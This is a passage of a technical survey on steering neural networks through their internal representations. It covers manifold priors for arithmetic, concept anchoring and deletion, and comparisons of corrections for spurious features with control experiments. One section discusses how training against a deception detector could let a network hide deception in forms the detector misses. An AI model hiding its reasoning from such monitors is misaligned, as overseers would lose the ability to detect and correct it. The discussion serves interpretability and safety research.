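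The advantage depends heavily on the tokenizer. In a test with two-digit numbers, splitting each number into digits let a model with no prior reach 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner. This was about as fast as the best prior on whole-number tokens, and adding a prior to the digit tokens helped little. The helix seems mainly to supply the place values that whole-number tokens don't show.

Hong and colleagues also varied when and where the prior acted. In one version, it applied only to numbers that occur in ordinary web text. When the prior started after 5% of training, the model reached 90% accuracy after 86 million tokens. Starting it at the first step delayed this to 126 million tokens and harmed the prediction of ordinary text eight times as much. They suggest that a prior adds little before the model has begun to represent numbers. Anchoring red in a reserved axis, by contrast, requires repulsion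 early in training to clear that axis.

The helix helped when it acted on the numbers to be added, but not when it acted on the token that predicts the answer, where a helix for the sum lowered average accuracy from 63.9% to 31.9%.

A second set of experiments involved fine-tuning partly trained versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia, another family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The prior acted at four layers in the first half of the network. With the prior, an early version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 reached 90% accuracy on addition about five times sooner and finished at 100% instead of about 95%. The benefit was largest while a model was still learning to add. In all four sizes of OLMo-2, the prior reduced accuracy once the model could solve more than about 80% of the problems without it.

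### Six shapes at once, and the failures

Hong and colleagues then gave a 53-million-parameter model six priors at once. The table again shows accuracy averaged over training. The model without priors uses its best learning rate for each task.

| Concept | Shape | Without priors | With six priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Helix | 23.6% | 70.5% |
| Physical dimensions | Three-dimensional lattice | 47.3% | 81.2% |
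| Cities | Sphere | 86.3% | 92.6% |
| Countries | Sphere | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| Pairs of values that each wrap round after six | Torus (doughnut) | 63.0% | 85.0% |
| Points on a five-by-five grid | Grid | 41.0% | 60.6% |

The last five rows are weaker evidence than they look because their targets encode the answers. The city questions are about which of two cities is closer to a third, and a prior that places every city at its position on the globe supplies that information. The helix doesn't contain the answers to addition problems in the same way, and its gain persisted as models grew, reaching 49.9 points at 1.07 billion parameters.

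The priors were active from 5% to 40% of the way through training. After they stopped, the model lost some of its lead, and on the torus and the grid it finished slightly below the best models trained without priors. When the priors stayed on until the end, it finished ahead on all six concepts.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on three operations at once with a single helix raised accuracy by 13.0 points on addition and 18.9 on subtraction, but lowered it by 11.8 on multiplication. Hong and colleagues tried targets better suited to multiplication, such as logarithms and prime factors, but none helped on problems in the training format.

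They also screened 36 kinds of concept, using circles for cycles, lines for orders, spheres for places and trees for taxonomies. In all 216 runs with a prior, the activations took on the target shape, with a CKA of at least 0.91. But among the tasks whose target shape did not encode the answers, only those on numbers and months improved reliably.

Copying the arrangement of numbers from a fully trained model gave mixed results. In fine-tuning, a partly trained OLMo-2 reached 17.6% accuracy when its representations of numbers had to match the arrangement in the fully trained version of the same model, compared with 18.0% without a prior and 28.3% with the ideal helix. In training from scratch, however, an arrangement copied from OLMo-2 gave the small model most of the benefit of the helix.

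### Does placing a concept change how much a network relies on it?

Nothing in the anchor term refers to the network's output, so a network can satisfy it without becoming any more or less sensitive to the concept. Take the toy model of hair and collars, c + 3s. Suppose that a layer stores the two mixed together, as c + s and c − s, and that the head gives them weights of 2 and −1. Anchoring collars to the second axis could change the layer's contents to c and s. The head would then adjust its weights to 1 and 3, and the output would still be

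2(c + s) − (c − s) = c + 3s

Anchoring changes where the concept is represented, but the sensitivity to collars stays at 3. After anchoring, someone can delete the second axis, which leaves only c and changes how much the network relies on the concept.

Like many of the earlier methods, this requires exceptions in the data. Without them, the anchor may pull hair colour onto the same axis as collars, and deleting the axis would remove both. The colour experiments do not test this because they contain no spurious feature. An autoencoder has to use red to reconstruct red, so there is no unwanted reliance to reduce.

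A prior on the shape of a model's representations can change which factors the model relies on, because the model may learn a procedure that uses the imposed coordinates. Hong and colleagues showed this by keeping some three-digit numbers out of all the arithmetic problems in training, so that the model saw them only in web text. Without a prior, the model solved at most about 11% of the problems that contained a held-out number between 700 and 999. With a helix prior on the input vectors for the numbers, it solved 99%. They then gave each held-out number the coordinates of a different number. In seven of eight runs, the model answered 94% to 99% of the problems as if the held-out number were that other number, so the imposed position determined the answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, training overwrote the coordinates soon after the prior stopped, and accuracy fell.

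Changing a trained model's coordinates gives further evidence that it uses them. When Hong and colleagues moved a number's activation to the helix point of a wrong number, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 dropped from 49% to 2%, while a change of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Moving each activation to the ideal helix point for its own number never helped, so a more regular helix helps only if it is present during training.

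Training with all six priors also changed which information the model used for physical dimensions. Hong and colleagues removed the part of the activation that represents answers about the torus. This cut accuracy on dimensions by 44 to 46 points in the model trained with all six priors, and by 1.5 to 5 points in the model trained with the dimensions prior alone. The sums on the torus resemble those for dimensions, and the model trained with all six priors had apparently come to use one code for both.

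In one experiment, a concept stayed in place but the model stopped using it properly. The model was trained with the dimensions prior alone, and its accuracy on dimensions fell after the prior stopped acting. A linear read-out could still recover the correct answer almost perfectly from the last layers, even for questions the model got wrong, so the failure must have come in the final step from the activation to the output. This experiment and the torus experiment each used only two pairs of runs.

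### The worry about training on internal signals

Anchoring and manifold priors both train a network on its internal representations, which researchers also use to inspect it. Some critics call this "the most forbidden technique" because it might make the network's behaviour harder to detect from those representations. For example, if a loss penalises activations that a detector recognises as deceptive, the network can lower the loss by ceasing to deceive or by representing deception in a form the detector misses. Ustaomeroglu and Qu encountered a milder version of this problem when misalignment returned through features they had not penalised.

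*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring never penalises a network for representing a concept, so it creates no pressure to hide one. The loss only indicates where the concept should go, and any removal happens after training. This is a good answer for the anchor term, which rewards the network for representing the concept in the expected place. The repulsion terms penalise the network for placing red on red's own axis early in training, but the network can still use the other axes to represent it. The reply would no longer hold if developers penalised activity along the anchored direction in later training.

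A network may store a concept twice even without training pressure to hide it. If the activation for red has a cosine of 0.99 with the anchor, the part at right angles to the anchor has a length of 0.14, which is enough to hold a second copy. If the axis were deleted, rescaling the activation would magnify that copy. The large errors for red suggest that the decoder found no usable copy in the colour networks, but a language model has many more layers and dimensions that could hold one.

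Deletion can also leave clues about what was deleted. In the earlier example, it shortens the encoder's output for red from about 5 to 0.11 before rescaling. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that these lengths might reveal which inputs had lost their concept, and that this could help an attacker restore it.

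## Tests of whether the steering causes the improvement

Researchers who propose a correction usually choose the data on which they compare it with other corrections. Delzer and Bender instead applied five corrections to the same faulty networks. Even a fair comparison only shows that accuracy rose. It might have risen because the network stopped relying on the spurious feature, or because the extra loss term acted as a general regulariser. Other researchers have run controls to distinguish between these explanations, and the results have not always indicated that the steering caused the improvement.

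### Five corrections of the same networks

Delzer and Bender chose difficult conditions to resemble medical data. Most of their datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of images, which leaves two minority groups with 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric versions, the spurious feature occurs in half of one class and only 2% of the other, which leaves one minority group of the same size. The validation set has the same correlation as the training set. The test sets are larger, and most contain equal numbers of images from each group.

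- In Squares, an artificial dataset, the network judges whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- In Smiling, which uses CelebA faces, the opacity of a watermark is spurious.
- In Blond, also from CelebA, the label is hair colour and gender is spurious.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue with and without breast cancer from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.
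- Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The network should count layers of cells to tell whether a follicle is growing, but size is an easier clue. This dataset keeps its natural, milder imbalance.

The starting network in each case was a ResNet-18 with no pretraining. On symmetric Squares, it scored 97.5% on the validation set and 51.1% on the balanced test set.

Two of the corrections were P-ClArC, which shifts activations along a concept direction, and Right Reason ClArC, which penalises the slope along it. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) needs no concept direction. It raises the weights of groups with high losses and minimises the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues used this loss on CelebA. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network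 already extracts the core feature but gives it too little weight.

### Adding the missing exceptions

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation changes the data instead. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too.

The model c + 3s gives a blonde person with a bare neck a score of 4. Darkening the hair cannot change the answer, because even c = −1 leaves a score of 2, but adding a collar can make the score negative by lowering s below −1/3. The generator therefore produces a blonde person in a collar, and the teacher still labels the person "blonde". This "false counterfactual" joins the training set with that label and provides the kind of exception that the data lacked.

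Bender co-invented the method, which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced with human experts as the teachers. It can work even when the training data contain no exceptions. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, whether or not those labels have changed. Delzer and Bender kept only the false counterfactuals, because the others mostly add to groups that are already large.

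The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. All methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Right Reason ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
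| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
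| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was best on six of the nine datasets. The other methods had only eight images from each minority group, while this one generated more. But its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on a balanced version of the same data, so the method had information that no other method received. The comparison therefore shows how much a good teacher helps, and is less informative about which method makes the best use of the same data.

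On asymmetric Camelyon17, the method's accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong, so the problem is hard to fix. The method was also the slowest of the five.

Right Reason ClArC came second on average. Squares gives unusually direct evidence about how it works, because the images depend on two main numbers and one can plot the network's answer for every combination. Before correction, the class boundary on symmetric Squares followed the background almost entirely. After Right Reason ClArC, the boundary on asymmetric Squares was close to the ideal one, which depends only on the small square.

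Deep Feature Reweighting did badly partly because it had only 32 images to learn from, and the networks had usually memorised them already, so the loss was close to zero and left little to correct. Its inventors recommend using images that the network has not trained on, but setting some aside would have left every method with less data.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on held-out images. On skin lesions, an uncorrected ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 33.5%. Reweighting with 25 images per group lowered this to 20.6%, while 200 per group raised it to 73.0%. The paper's method, which switches off the sparse-autoencoder features that correlate most with the spurious feature, reached 74.9% with 25 images per group. But on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, it reached at most 50.7%,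 while reweighting reached at least 56.0%.

### Group labels from heat maps

Group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels found by Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heat map for every image and groups similar heat maps. If a network classifies some faces by the mouth and others by the watermark, their heat maps should form separate clusters.

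The clusters matched the true groups well on Squares, but the researchers could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. On symmetric Smiling, the technique marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only 20% of them had one.

With so few minority images, accidental patterns could be more prominent than the intended one. Some Camelyon17 images have a black bar across them, and the technique picked out the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, it often sorted faces by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have drawn them.

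Using automatic labels instead of the true ones had a large but inconsistent effect on Right Reason ClArC. Its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no correction, but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Squares. The automatic labels for symmetric Squares were almost identical to the true ones, so label errors cannot explain the rise, which points to a problem with tuning.

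### Tuning on two images

For every method except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, Delzer and Bender chose the settings that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. A minority group with two validation images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose that a bad model gets each minority image right half the time. It then gets both right with a probability of 25%. If someone tries 20 such settings and their results are independent, the probability that at least one looks perfect on that group is

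1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%

A large search is therefore likely to find a setting that did well by chance, and may reject a better one that failed on an unusual image.

In some of the experiments, choosing settings by validation accuracy did not give the best test accuracy. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the shift came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%. The same model with a pattern-based direction would have scored 81.1%, but this advantage did not appear on the validation set.

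Poor model selection affected Right Reason ClArC most, because the method has many settings and small changes to them had large effects. On symmetric Smiling with automatic labels, the selected model scored 57.0%. Another of the 20 models with the best validation scores would have come close to the best result with true labels, so the concept direction was good enough and the problem was the selection. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting have few settings, so lucky results were less likely.

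Each dataset had only one starting network, so small differences in the table mean little. The comparison also didn't include either ClArC method with a random direction. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the additional fine-tuning, in which case a random direction would have helped too.

### Better accuracy without better heat maps

Doubts about whether steering causes the improvement are older than most of these methods. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to confirm that a network generalises better if it relies on the right part of an image. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. They also trained networks to detect pneumonia, with the direction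 of the X-ray beam through the body as the spurious feature.

A mask marked the relevant part of each X-ray. RRR and a similar method called GradMask penalised slopes outside the mask. ActDiff, the researchers' own method, shuffled the pixels outside the mask and penalised any resulting change in the network's activations. As a control, they also trained networks only on the shuffled images.

In the table, AUC is the probability that the network scores a sick patient higher than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the strongest part of the heat map, divided by the total area they cover.

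| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For hearts, ActDiff and GradMask moved the heat map much closer to the mask but improved the predictions only slightly. For pneumonia, ActDiff improved the predictions most but had the lowest overlap between heat map and mask. Across all the runs on real X-rays, there was no clear relation between overlap and accuracy.

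On artificial images, where the spurious feature was a box in a corner, the two did improve together. This suggests that the masks failed on the X-rays because the spurious features extended into the relevant region, as did the added brightness that made RRR fail on hand X-rays. The heat maps may also be poor measures of what a network uses, in which case we can infer less about the steering from the weak relation.

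The corrections reduced performance when the data had no spurious correlation to correct. On a version of the pneumonia data without one, standard training reached an AUC of 0.76 and ActDiff only 0.60.

### Irrelevant and random targets

A year later, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan asked what happens if the network is steered towards the wrong place (*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, 2020). They studied visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a picture. Such networks often ignore the picture and give the most common training answer for that type of question. In the test set, VQA-CPv2, different answers are common, so this habit leads to errors.

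Two methods had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points. Both use people's judgements of which image regions matter. HINT trains the network so that its sensitivity to the regions follows people's ranking of their importance, while SCR penalises the network if unimportant regions affect its score for the correct answer more than important ones do. Shrestha and colleagues kept the methods but replaced the human judgements. In one version they inverted the judgements, so that the network was trained to be sensitive to irrelevant regions. In others they used random targets, which were either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data.

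| Regions the network learns to use | HINT: test | SCR: test | HINT: training | SCR: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those people chose | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Without either method, the network scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set. All the versions therefore gained about eight or nine points on the test set and lost accuracy on the training set. The human versions and the others were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

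Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the network fit the training data less well, so that it partly forgets which answers were common. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pulls the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the data gave 48.9% accuracy.

This is strong evidence because the control removes the proposed cause and the effect remains. A general regularising effect should also lower accuracy on datasets where the common answers are the same in training and testing. VQAv2 is such a dataset, and on it HINT and SCR with human targets lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

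Networks trained with the human targets did rely on relevant regions slightly more often than the others. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The steering was too weak to affect accuracy measurably, so the experiment doesn't show what stronger steering would do.

### A slope that is zero only at the training images

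One reason for weak steering is that RRR penalises slopes only at the training images. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argued in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a network can satisfy the penalty at those images while still using the spurious feature everywhere else.

The toy model shows how. Replace c + 3s with

f = c + 4.5s − 1.5s³

The function's slope in s is 4.5 − 4.5s², which is zero at s = 1 and s = −1 and positive in between. Only s = 1 and s = −1 occur in training, so the penalty is zero. The outputs on the training photographs are still 4 and −4. But for a blonde person in a collar, f = 1 − 4.5 + 1.5 = −2, the same wrong output that c + 3s gives.

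Heo and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network with two inputs. Near each training point, the boundary between the classes didn't depend on the spurious input, but it curved in the gaps between points. A strong ridge penalty straightened it by making the whole function smoother. They also proved, for a standard model of smooth functions, that a slope penalty protects over longer distances only if the functions are very smooth. That smoothness also limits how sharply the network can respond to the core feature.

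Their remedy is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

L(x) + α max L(x + m·ε), over all ε with no component larger than κ

Here m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest, and κ limits the size of the change. In the example, lowering s from 1 to 0.5 reduces the output from 4 to 3.06, so the loss now partly reflects the reliance on collars. With a change of 2, the loss would reflect it fully.

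Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three alternatives: random changes, adversarial changes found by following the gradient, and a calculation that bounds the effect of every allowed change but suits only small networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of these. In the digit images, half the picture is a decoy that reveals the label, and it switches sides at random. The plant task is to spot diseased leaves, and the spurious feature is the background. The skin task is to spot cancer, and many of the harmless lesions have coloured patches beside them.

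| Training | Digits with decoy | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Slope penalty (RRR) | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial changes and slope penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Random changes fail when there are many irrelevant pixels, because a network can average over those pixels. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). When K = 10, this weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature and 0.1 if there are 90.

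The large gain from combining the methods on digits has a related explanation. Heo and colleagues divided the slope on the decoy half by the slope on the digit half. The slope penalty reduced the decoy slope to 0.0023, but the ratio was still 0.26 because the network had become insensitive to the digit too. Training against bounded changes gave a decoy slope of 6.7, almost 3,000 times larger, but a ratio of only 0.05. Comparing the decoy slopes alone would therefore have favored the slope penalty.

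RRR also reduced wanted sensitivity on the skin images, where the loss matters more because it means missed cancers. It raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Adding adversarial changes raised accuracy to 69.6% on the harmless lesions and 70.4% on cancers, but the network still missed more cancers than before any correction.

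### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the slope penalty but stopped evaluating it only at the training image. Their objective penalises the steepest slope that the irrelevant features can produce anywhere within a distance ε:

L(x) + λ max ‖m·∇f(x + m·ξ)‖, over all ξ shorter than ε

This makes the explanation itself robust, since a small change to the irrelevant pixels can no longer turn a small slope into a large one. The cubic model has a slope of 4.5 at s = 0, and an ε just above 1 brings that point within range of a photograph with s = 1. The model's reliance on collars between the training points therefore no longer goes undetected.

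The penalty also limits the effect of larger changes to the irrelevant features. If the slope in these features stays below δ throughout the region, moving them by a distance ε can change the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit of δε(1 + ε/2). The penalty doesn't include slopes in the relevant features, so the network can still use those features.

The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, so the paper approximates it by random sampling, a gradient search or an upper bound. It reports 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, including that of Heo and colleagues, and average accuracy about six percentage points higher. The tests covered medical images and text. Masks for 20% of the training examples were enough for a clear improvement, and the quality of the masks mattered as well as their number.

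Masks may be most useful where data are scarce. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports larger gains on imbalanced data, where requesting explanations for only the minority group was enough.

### What a convincing test would include

The right measurement would have revealed each of these failures. The table compares four models that differ in how they use hair colour c and the collar feature s.

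| Model | Slope in s in training | Slope in c | Score: blonde, bare neck | Score: blonde, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4c | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| c + 4.5s − 1.5s³ | 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5c − s | −1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The slope in s is zero for three of them, but we want only 4c. Measuring the slope in c as well shows which one has stopped responding to anything. Heo and colleagues' ratio does this for pixels. For concept directions, one could report the slopes along both the wanted and the unwanted concept.

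A test set with the correlation reversed shows that the cubic model fails, since it gives a blonde person in a collar a score of −2. But 5c − s does best on this set, even though it treats a collar as evidence for blonde hair, and on VQA-CPv2 networks did better by fitting the training data badly. Tests therefore also need images with the original correlation and images with none. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a network that used the picture should not need to lose much training accuracy.

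None of these measurements identifies the cause of an improvement. To do that, researchers have to repeat the procedure with a meaningless target, such as a random mask or a random direction, as some of the experiments on misalignment in language models did. This control should affect training as strongly as the real target does. In a layer with 512 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given concept, and the network may hardly respond to it, so a penalty along it could be too weak to regularise the network. One could strengthen the penalty until training accuracy falls as much as it does with the real concept. Another control uses the same concept pictures but shuffles their labels before computing the direction.

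Tuning needs the same care, because minority images in the validation set supply information that a user may not have. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on validation data in which the correlation was reversed, and Ahsan and colleagues used a balanced validation set. It is stricter to fix the settings in advance or choose them on data like the training set, as Tiwari and Shenoy did in one of their feature sieve experiments.

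For Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, Delzer and Bender used the share of altered images whose new label the teacher accepted to decide when to stop training. This requires the teacher but no group labels. When only a few minority images are available, researchers can report the test accuracy of all the leading settings, as Delzer and Bender did for Right Reason ClArC, to show how much of a result depended on which setting was chosen.
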